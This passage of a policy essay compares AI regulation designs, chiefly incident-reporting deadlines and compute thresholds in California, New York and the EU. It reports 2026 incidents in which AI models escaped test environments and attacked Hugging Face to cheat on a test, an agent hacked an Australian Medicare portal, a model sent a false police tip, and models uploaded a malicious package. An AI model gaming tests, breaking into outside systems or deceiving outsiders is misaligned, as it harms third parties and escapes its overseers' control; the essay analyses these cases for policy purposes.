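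Schuett and colleagues reply that bad incentives don't clearly favour either approach. A company that would misuse a general duty may also comply with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They cite Volkswagen, which evaded a precise emissions limit by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the precisely specified official test and reduced pollution while it was running. Detailed rules can also discourage research into better safety methods, because a developer gains little from inventing one if the law still requires the old method.

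They proposed oversight to deal with untrustworthy companies. Regulators would have powers to investigate and correct bad practices, and might require a safety case before each deployment. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, while independent parties would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. They would prefer a more rules-heavy approach if policymakers knew which safety measures to require, if people outside the companies could develop such measures equally well, and if legal certainty were a central aim, but they did not think these conditions held.

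This is a good reply to a proposal for detailed technical rules, but it depends on oversight that is still mostly missing. American states have adopted much of the flexibility but little of the supervision. Even the audits in Illinois will not judge whether a developer's remaining risk is acceptable. Without that supervision, a flexible law comes close to the self-regulation that Schuett and colleagues wanted to avoid.

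The two sides are also closer than their labels suggest. ARI calls for a "rules-based" federal law, but many of its minimum conditions concern who has authority. Government would set and enforce mandatory standards, someone independent of the developer would verify compliance, and officials would follow a defined procedure before restricting a model. ARI also wants "adequate safeguards" for dangerous capabilities, which is worded like a general duty. A goal-setting regime could meet most of these conditions if its regulator had enough power and staff. Writing detailed technical tests would be harder for that regulator, because it would need expertise that both sides agree is scarce outside the companies.

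### Company conduct and the state of the technology

A weak regulator gains most from rules that take little technical knowledge to write and that give it information or time to act. This suggests testing any fixed requirement by whether the fixed part describes how the company and the regulator deal with each other or the current state of the technology. Deadlines, rights of access and periods for keeping records mostly describe those dealings. A named training method, a benchmark score or a list of dangerous capabilities describes the technology, and is more likely to need replacing. Britain's nuclear licence conditions follow a similar division.

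Two sample rules from Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference. One would require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its behaviour. The same chapter cites research suggesting that changes to a model's internal representations may be better at making it refuse harmful requests. A legislature that had written the first technique into law would have had to reconsider it almost at once. The other rule would require an evaluation for dangerous capabilities before release. It fixes when the developer must act but leaves the method open, so it can still apply when techniques change.

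Many requirements combine rules about conduct with expectations about what models will do. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is about conduct, but its definition of an incident depends partly on what legislators expect models to do. The definition apparently left out the OpenAI hack, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. It is therefore better to decide separately whether each part of a requirement should be fixed.

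Even a rule about conduct can depend on the technology. A fixed waiting period before an outsider may publish a software flaw is useful only if the company can normally fix the flaw in that time. A yearly review of a safety framework makes sense if AI development changes little in a year, but a developer that releases several models a year may need to review its framework more often.

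## Incident reporting deadlines

A deadline for reporting incidents has five parts: which events count, when the clock starts, how much time is allowed, who receives the report, and what it must contain. The time allowed is the easiest part to compare between laws, but it mattered little in 2026 because the year's best-known incidents probably did not meet the American definitions.

### Periods, starting points and recipients

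California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The legal research site CounselStack reproduces the law's reporting section.

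New York has the same 24-hour rule but will otherwise allow only 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The text does not specify which applies when the two dates differ. The earlier date makes more sense, because otherwise a company could extend its deadline by delaying its determination. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* supports that reading, since it describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

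Illinois also chose 72 hours. The California Legislature passed the same deadline in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed. The deadline California enacted a year later is 15 days, five times as long.

The EU's AI Act tells providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and gives no number. The numbers are in the voluntary Code, whose safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets a different period for each type of harm. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

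| Part | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | Awareness that the company's model was involved |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law |
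| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate period |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| First report | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities |
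| Later reports | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Update at least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |

A company following the Code has to report an incident once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, though the Code allows for exceptional circumstances. The company can provide its analysis of the underlying cause in a later report.

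The Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a cybersecurity breach, probably because an intruder may still be inside the system and early notice can limit the damage, while the cause of a death may take longer to establish. The Code's periods of two, ten and 15 days match those that Article 73 of the AI Act sets for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats Article 73 as separate from the duty on general-purpose models. The five-day period for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 73, which causes a problem with the definition.

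### Which events count

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as covering the same four kinds of event as California's definition. Two are deception of the developer and harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers loss of control of a frontier model, and unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, a model's weights, but only if either of these leads to death or bodily injury.

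A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A model that stole $900 million from a bank without hurting anyone would probably fall below the threshold.

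Only the deception branch can apply before anybody has suffered harm. It sensibly excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, since developers would otherwise have to report successful tests. But if a model deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking skills, the event could still count, provided it also demonstrated the increased risk.

Wider definitions were available. SB 53's own whistleblower provisions, in FindLaw's copy, include interference with model weights that causes only property damage, and they also apply to foundation models below the compute threshold. New York's original RAISE Act went further and did not require an injury. In the New York State Senate's earlier text, a "safety incident" could be a frontier model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of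 critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's. Months later, several models did roughly what the original definition described.

The EU's threshold is lower, but it also has a gap because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, the five-day deadline may apply only when a cybersecurity breach also causes one of these harms.

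The Hugging Face hack made this a practical question in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their test. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU, but Hennis (2026) questioned in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* whether the EU AI Act required one. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A regulator should not have to rely on a developer's generous reading of the law to learn that a model has attacked another company.

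### The Medicare breach as a timeline

A less destructive intrusion shows how each deadline would have worked. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI model that uses software to carry out tasks) was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. The dates below come mainly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

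| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
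| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or passwords.

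SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, because nobody died or was injured, the losses were nowhere near $1 billion, and the published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The same would be true of the RAISE Act if it had been in force, because it uses the same definition. Under the EU Code, the breach could fit the five-day category, but the AI Act's definition raises the same doubt as in the Hugging Face case. It is also debatable whether a breach with no apparent European victim should go to a European regulator.

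Suppose that each instrument had covered the breach, and that the clock started on 12 August.

| Instrument | Deadline for the first report | Days earlier than OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | 15 August | 26 |
| EU Code (5 days) | 17 August | 24 |
| SB 53 (15 days) | 27 August | 14 |

Even the most lenient deadline would have brought a report two weeks sooner. The reporting period could have started before 12 August, which is only the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach. Under a reasonable-belief test, a regulator could ask when an engineer first saw the relevant records and how much those records revealed.

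But the report would have gone to authorities in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of these deadlines requires a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into, except perhaps where someone's life is in danger and that organisation is the appropriate authority. Services Australia needed the information most urgently, because it could repair the flaw before someone else found it. Australia's prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

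### A false police tip and Anthropic's tests

Some incidents would fall below even a much lower harm threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

The tip injured nobody, and submitting a public form is not a cyberattack, so the tip falls outside the state definitions and almost certainly outside the EU's. The reporting duties in California and New York also cover only models above the compute threshold, which Haiku 4.5 may not reach because Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. If it is below the threshold, California would merely encourage Anthropic to report even a serious incident involving it, although a false accusation can do the same damage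 however much compute was used to train the model.

Anthropic's other disclosures are closer to the Hugging Face case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the deception branch probably does not apply, and there was no known death or injury to trigger the others.

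These cases show a weakness in defining incidents by the harm they cause. Whether a break-in causes a billion dollars of damage may depend on which server the model happens to reach or how quickly somebody notices. A regulator that hears only about disasters learns nothing from the many similar failures that did not end in disaster. For the same reason, aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

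The Code partly remedies this. If a near miss undermines a company's earlier argument that its model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its Model Report, which contains that argument. It should send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. But the company only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", so this route is much slower than an incident report.

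### Whether EU law reaches research testing

Some lawyers argue that even if a break-in is serious enough, the AI Act does not apply when it happens during research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development work on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. OpenAI says the Australian breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", which fits this argument well.

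The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent inside a government's web portal has reached the real world, but a company that meant to keep its model in a sealed environment can reply that it never ran such a trial. On that reading, the Act would cover a planned and supervised field test but not an accidental escape, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's purpose.

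A better reply is that the exemption covers work done before release, so it gives little help to a company testing a model that is already on sale. Otherwise identical incidents could therefore fall under different rules if one escaped agent ran on a released model and another on its unreleased successor. The Code calls for companies to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which supports a broad reading of the statute, but a voluntary code can't extend the statute it interprets.

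The Commission has acted as though it has at least some authority here. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews. The AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the requests as the first test of how the rules apply to such incidents. Formal cases could open in December 2026 or slip into January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. No court has yet ruled on the exemption.

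The American laws handle internal use of models better than the EU rules do. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, and their incident forms include a question about whether the event involved internal use. If a company's own test killed someone, the company would have to report it in California but might be exempt in the EU. The EU rules could also cover some incidents that California's law doesn't, such as a break-in that caused $10 million of damage.

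### Early, frequent and late reports

Companies can reasonably object that 72 hours is too short to understand what a model did, and that a rushed report may blame the wrong cause or raise a false alarm. Regulators usually address this by requiring very little at first. The EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, for instance, requires operators of essential services to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The AI Code follows a similar pattern and lets a company record which facts it does not yet have. California and New York require only four items and exempt the reports from public-records requests, so an early mistake need not become public.

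The state laws are weaker on follow-up. A developer "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so it could send a three-sentence notice on time and never explain the cause. A short deadline works better with a compulsory second report. One of the four required items, the reasons why the event qualifies, also takes more work than it appears to. Under a definition based on catastrophic risk, lawyers could need more than 72 hours to establish those reasons. Establishing that a model had entered a system without permission would be much quicker.

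A simpler trigger would produce more reports, perhaps too many. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review covering billions of agent runs. If a model entered a system without authorization in one run out of ten million, every billion runs would produce 100 reports. A small regulator might struggle to find the important ones. It could ask for reports of serious events within days and accept a monthly list of the rest. The Code already lets companies combine similar incidents into one report, as long as they meet the deadline for the first.

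For now, the state definitions are more likely to produce too few reports than too many. Some evidence will be available soon. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first annual summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. If California's summary is nearly empty after the events of 2026, legislators should not conclude that little happened.

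The most serious objection is that companies discover incidents too slowly for the deadline to matter. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed before OpenAI's email, 54 of them before its security team is known to have documented the breach. A 72-hour deadline starting then would still have left a total of 57 days. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give companies a reason not to look very hard for incidents.

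A reasonable-belief test helps only after somebody has noticed signs of an incident. Legislators can impose a separate duty to look for incidents. Starting the clock when the incident occurs wouldn't solve the problem, because a company can't report what it doesn't know about. Under the Code, companies review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell outsiders how to report problems to them. Companies might learn from these sources about a hack that the victim has noticed, but not about one like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in its own records. A rule could require developers to search agent records at fixed intervals, which would work only if they had kept those records. The rule should not prescribe the search method, which will change as agents do more and leave different traces.

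A legal duty to notify doesn't guarantee speed either. Australia's privacy law tells organisations to report serious data breaches as soon as practicable, after an assessment that should normally take no more than 30 days. An audit found that Services Australia reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. One agency's record can't show that a fixed deadline in hours would have worked better, but it would at least have made each late report easy to identify.

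### Which parts will last

A fixed deadline should remain suitable as technology changes, because it depends mainly on how fast a company can write a short notice and how soon the recipient needs it. The EU's data protection law has had a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches since 2018, even though methods of attack have changed a great deal. Faster AI agents could eventually justify a shorter deadline, since they can do more in three days than a human intruder can, but that would only require changing one number. Of the existing deadlines, California's 15 days is the hardest to defend for an intrusion that may still be under way.

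The starting point for the deadline should also last, provided that it includes reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The list of recipients should now be extended to include the affected organisation, which the developer should notify through a contact that someone monitors. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and senior officials learned of the breach more than a week after the email arrived.

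The definition of an incident needs the most revision. Thresholds based on deaths or dollars are precise, but they measure how badly an event turned out, and legislators chose them before seeing agents break into other organisations. A better trigger would be a model's unauthorised access to a computer system outside its developer's control. Computer-crime laws have used unauthorised access as a test for decades, and applying it does not require anyone to predict what the next model can do. It would require reports of the Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins within days of discovery, whether or not they caused serious harm.

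It would still miss the Philadelphia tip, because anyone may submit a tip. Covering that case would require a broader trigger, such as an agent deceiving or harming an outsider in a way nobody asked for. That wording needs interpretation, and the number of events it covers could grow quickly as more people use agents. A regulator with rulemaking power could adjust the trigger as reports come in, and Gluck notes that New York's new office has that power. California relies on recommendations to its legislature, and SB 53 singles out the definitions of frontier models and developers for review, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

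## Compute thresholds for notifying the regulator

A notification threshold is a level, usually of training compute, above which a developer must tell the regulator about a model. Like a 72-hour deadline, it is a number that the developer and the regulator can both check, but it depends on an assumption about how much compute it takes to train a model that warrants concern, and that assumption soon becomes outdated. Legislators use compute anyway because it is one of the few useful facts about a model that a developer can know before the model exists.

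### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

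Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The research institute Epoch AI lists the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 13 weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations.

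The developer settles most of these quantities before training starts, since it has to reserve the chips and choose the model's size by then. The European Commission's guidelines rely on this. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a passage from them on the planning and "upfront allocation of compute resources" that large models need. Nobody can measure the finished model's abilities before training.

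Outsiders have more trouble calculating a model's training compute, because many developers no longer publish the inputs. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI believes exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, it rates only nine estimates as high-precision. It inferred some of the others from test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The regulator therefore depends on the developer's own figure, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify it. Heim and Koessler are more optimistic, because cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used.

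There is also some dispute about what counts as training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 they put the compute for fine-tuning, the usual kind of post-training, at around 1% of pre-training compute, and at 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble also counts post-training and the computing used to produce artificial training data.

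The choice of which compute to count soon mattered more. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. They also wrote that a legal definition has to settle whether a training run that crashed and restarted counts twice, whether a failed experiment counts, and whether all later use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. These questions can be answered, but two states could answer them differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

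### The European and American thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and so has systemic risk. This is a rebuttable presumption, which means it applies automatically unless the company shows that it is wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second starting point matters for models only slightly above the threshold. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days at a steady rate and uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. It crosses the threshold on day 91, so a notice two weeks later would arrive after training had finished, even though a developer that planned the run knew the total before it started.

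When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model does not present systemic risk despite its size. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument, but if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that stops complying while it waits for an answer is therefore taking a risk.

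The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to the European Commission, the criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes its provider, because the Commission's guidelines count it as one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

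The American figure began purely as a notification threshold. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The three state laws then used the same number to define frontier developers instead, and added the $500 million revenue test to define large frontier developers.

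California does not require a developer to announce that it has crossed the threshold. Registration in New York and Illinois will identify the large developers but will not give notice of each new training run. California's law also gives state officials no power to designate models, so they cannot bring a capable model into scope if its developer trained it with less compute than the threshold.

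### One number, two kinds of drift

Two trends make a fixed threshold less accurate, and they call for opposite corrections. The largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers models well behind the frontier. Better algorithms and data also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a new model could fall below the threshold even though it is as capable as an older model above it.

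For either trend, the time a tenfold change takes is

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor).

If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold set at the frontier will be a tenth of the frontier after about 1.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth for language models at fivefold a year since 2020, which shortens the period to 1.4 years. If efficiency triples each year, a given capability needs a tenth of the compute after about 2.1 years.

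The figure for efficiency is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold a year, but from the cost of running models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and 50-fold.

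| Trend | Change per year | Time for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest runs | 4.5 times | 1.5 years |
| Growth of the largest runs, current estimate | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| Efficiency, older estimates | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Efficiency, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
| Efficiency, Ho's range | 2 to 50 times | 3.3 years to 7 months |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and some of the measured efficiency gains may depend on scale. In one experiment he describes, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, small training runs benefit less than the headline rates suggest, and models trained below a threshold will take longer to reach dangerous capabilities.

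Growth in frontier training compute could also slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which have been lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that contribution, compute growth would fall from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6, and a tenfold gap would take 1.8 years to open.

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations when the largest training run is exactly that size. If the largest run grows fivefold and efficiency improves threefold each year, then after two years the largest run is 2.5 × 10²⁷, but a developer can match the original model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The regulator should multiply the threshold by 25 if it wants to cover only the frontier, but divide it by nine if it wants to keep covering the original capability. Those two thresholds differ by a factor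 of 225, so no single update can satisfy both aims.

People have proposed moving the threshold in different directions, depending on what they want it to do. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies raising the threshold as those models advance, and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European figure to 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, focuses on catastrophic danger and argues for lowering the threshold as efficiency improves. It warns that compute-based rules would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

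A model can also become less dangerous while its abilities stay the same. Heim and Koessler point out that society may get better at handling attacks and failures, and that experience may show a class of models to be less risky than people feared. Either would justify raising the threshold, even if the regulator considers only absolute danger.

### From a few models to a few hundred

By mid-2025, the EU threshold was far below the compute used in the largest training runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one. If fivefold annual growth has continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be around ten times larger than Grok 4's, but developers seldom publish the figures needed to confirm this.

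Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops at mid-2025. Epoch lists another 22 that are probably below the threshold but could exceed it. The count leaves out variants built on the same original training run. It also doesn't measure how many models the EU regulates, because some of the 33 may not be on sale there and image or video generators may not qualify as general-purpose models.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how the number of frontier AI models will grow. They projected how much compute the world will use for AI, estimated the share that would go to training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

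| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

Each year adds more models than the last. The forecast probably undercounts models far behind the frontier, since its database includes only notable models, such as those with many users or citations.

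Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a separate projection from investment, hardware prices and the length of training runs. It estimated that about 80 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ by 2028, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranged from 61 to 528 under different assumptions about investment and competition. Even in the lowest case, the threshold would cover dozens of models, up from two in early 2025.

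Kumar and Manning found that the number of models covered each year is much steadier with a relative threshold. If the threshold covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a wide interval of six to 35.

### A filter for risky models

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but defend it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. It suits that purpose because more compute generally produces a more capable model. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training, and cutting compute to stay below the threshold usually makes the model weaker. Training with more compute also costs more, so the companies the threshold identifies can normally afford to deal with a regulator.

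In their view, crossing the threshold should give the regulator information and make the company investigate its model's risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the company needs. A regulator could impose some precautions at the threshold, as long as it can lift any that prove unnecessary.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), her argument is that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and that a threshold takes no account of what happens after training. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for. A threshold can be useful for alerting a regulator to a possible risk even if it doesn't measure how large that risk is.

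That reply works only if the threshold catches most of the dangerous models, and events since 2024 have made this more doubtful. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its small version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below the EU's threshold as well. A year later, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also predicts that GPT-6 will probably not repeat this.

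Reasoning models depend heavily on inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. The same model often does better with more computing time or several attempts at a problem. Software that lets it use tools and remember earlier steps can also add abilities. The training compute figure includes none of this. *Beyond Training* finds that the main threshold rules don't address inference, and concludes that training compute is still a useful first screen but isn't enough to govern a model after training.

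Ansari also assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. But the ratings assume a cooperative company, and none of the methods holds up against a determined government that runs the models itself. One person made the ratings. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

Inference compute would also make a poor trigger for early notice. It varies by user and question, and the developer can't know it before release. Monitoring individual queries would intrude on users' privacy far more than asking about a training run. Inference is therefore a good reason to distrust low training compute as evidence of safety, but it isn't a better measure for the notice a developer files before training.

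### Relative thresholds, money and companies

The expert working group that advised California before SB 53 took a similar view of thresholds in general. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and urged policymakers to be ready to change the metric as well as the cutoff. Scores on capability tests arrive too late to trigger a notice before training, but there are several other candidate metrics.

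| Trigger | Can the developer know it before training? | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Yes | Capable models trained efficiently or strengthened afterwards |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Only if somebody publishes the size of that run | Older models that are still dangerous |
| Cost of the training run | Roughly | Capable models that were cheap to train |
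| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Well-funded developers with few customers |
| Company spending on AI research | Yes, from budgets | Small developers |

A relative threshold solves the problem of growing numbers, but to apply it a developer would need to know the size of its largest competitor's training run, which the competitor may treat as a secret. The regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce a new threshold each year, but it would first need a notification rule to obtain them.

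A threshold set relative to the largest training run also lets models leave the regime for reasons unrelated to their safety. With Grok 4 as the largest run, a threshold of one tenth would be 5 × 10²⁵, which would exclude Llama 3.1 405B. Once somebody trained a model with ten times as much compute as Grok 4, xAI's earlier Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, would drop out too. This is acceptable if the regulator wants to study new frontier models, but not if it wants to keep track of models that could help somebody carry out an attack.

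Legislators can understand dollars more easily than FLOP, but dollar thresholds also become outdated. SB 1047 combined its compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, to avoid covering cheap models as computing prices fell. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, $100 million buys ten times as much computing after about 5.8 years. But the cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, so a cost threshold set at the frontier would be a tenth of the frontier cost after 1.8 years. A compute threshold would fall equally far behind only a few months sooner.

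The revenue test in the state laws is a reasonable way to spare small companies the expense of writing and maintaining a safety framework. But it would be a bad way to decide who should warn the regulator about a new model, because revenue is a weak indicator of what a model can do and the test depends on the previous year's sales.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main object of regulation. In their sample wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think this trigger would need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the set of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. In 2025 they counted five to ten such companies in the United States. If the dollar figure became outdated, the law would cover additional companies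 one at a time, whereas an outdated compute threshold would cover every new model that each company trains.

Their stronger argument is that a model-based law can't cover some risks. A developer might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from theft, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, or use a model internally alongside other systems that make the model more dangerous. Banks are regulated largely as companies for a similar reason. A safe product can become risky when the bank changes how it operates, which rarely happens with a medicine that has left the factory.

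They also warn against making dangerous properties the trigger. If discovering that a model could deceive its developer brought the developer under a strict law, the developer would have a reason not to investigate. Compute and spending avoid this problem because a developer has to plan both anyway.

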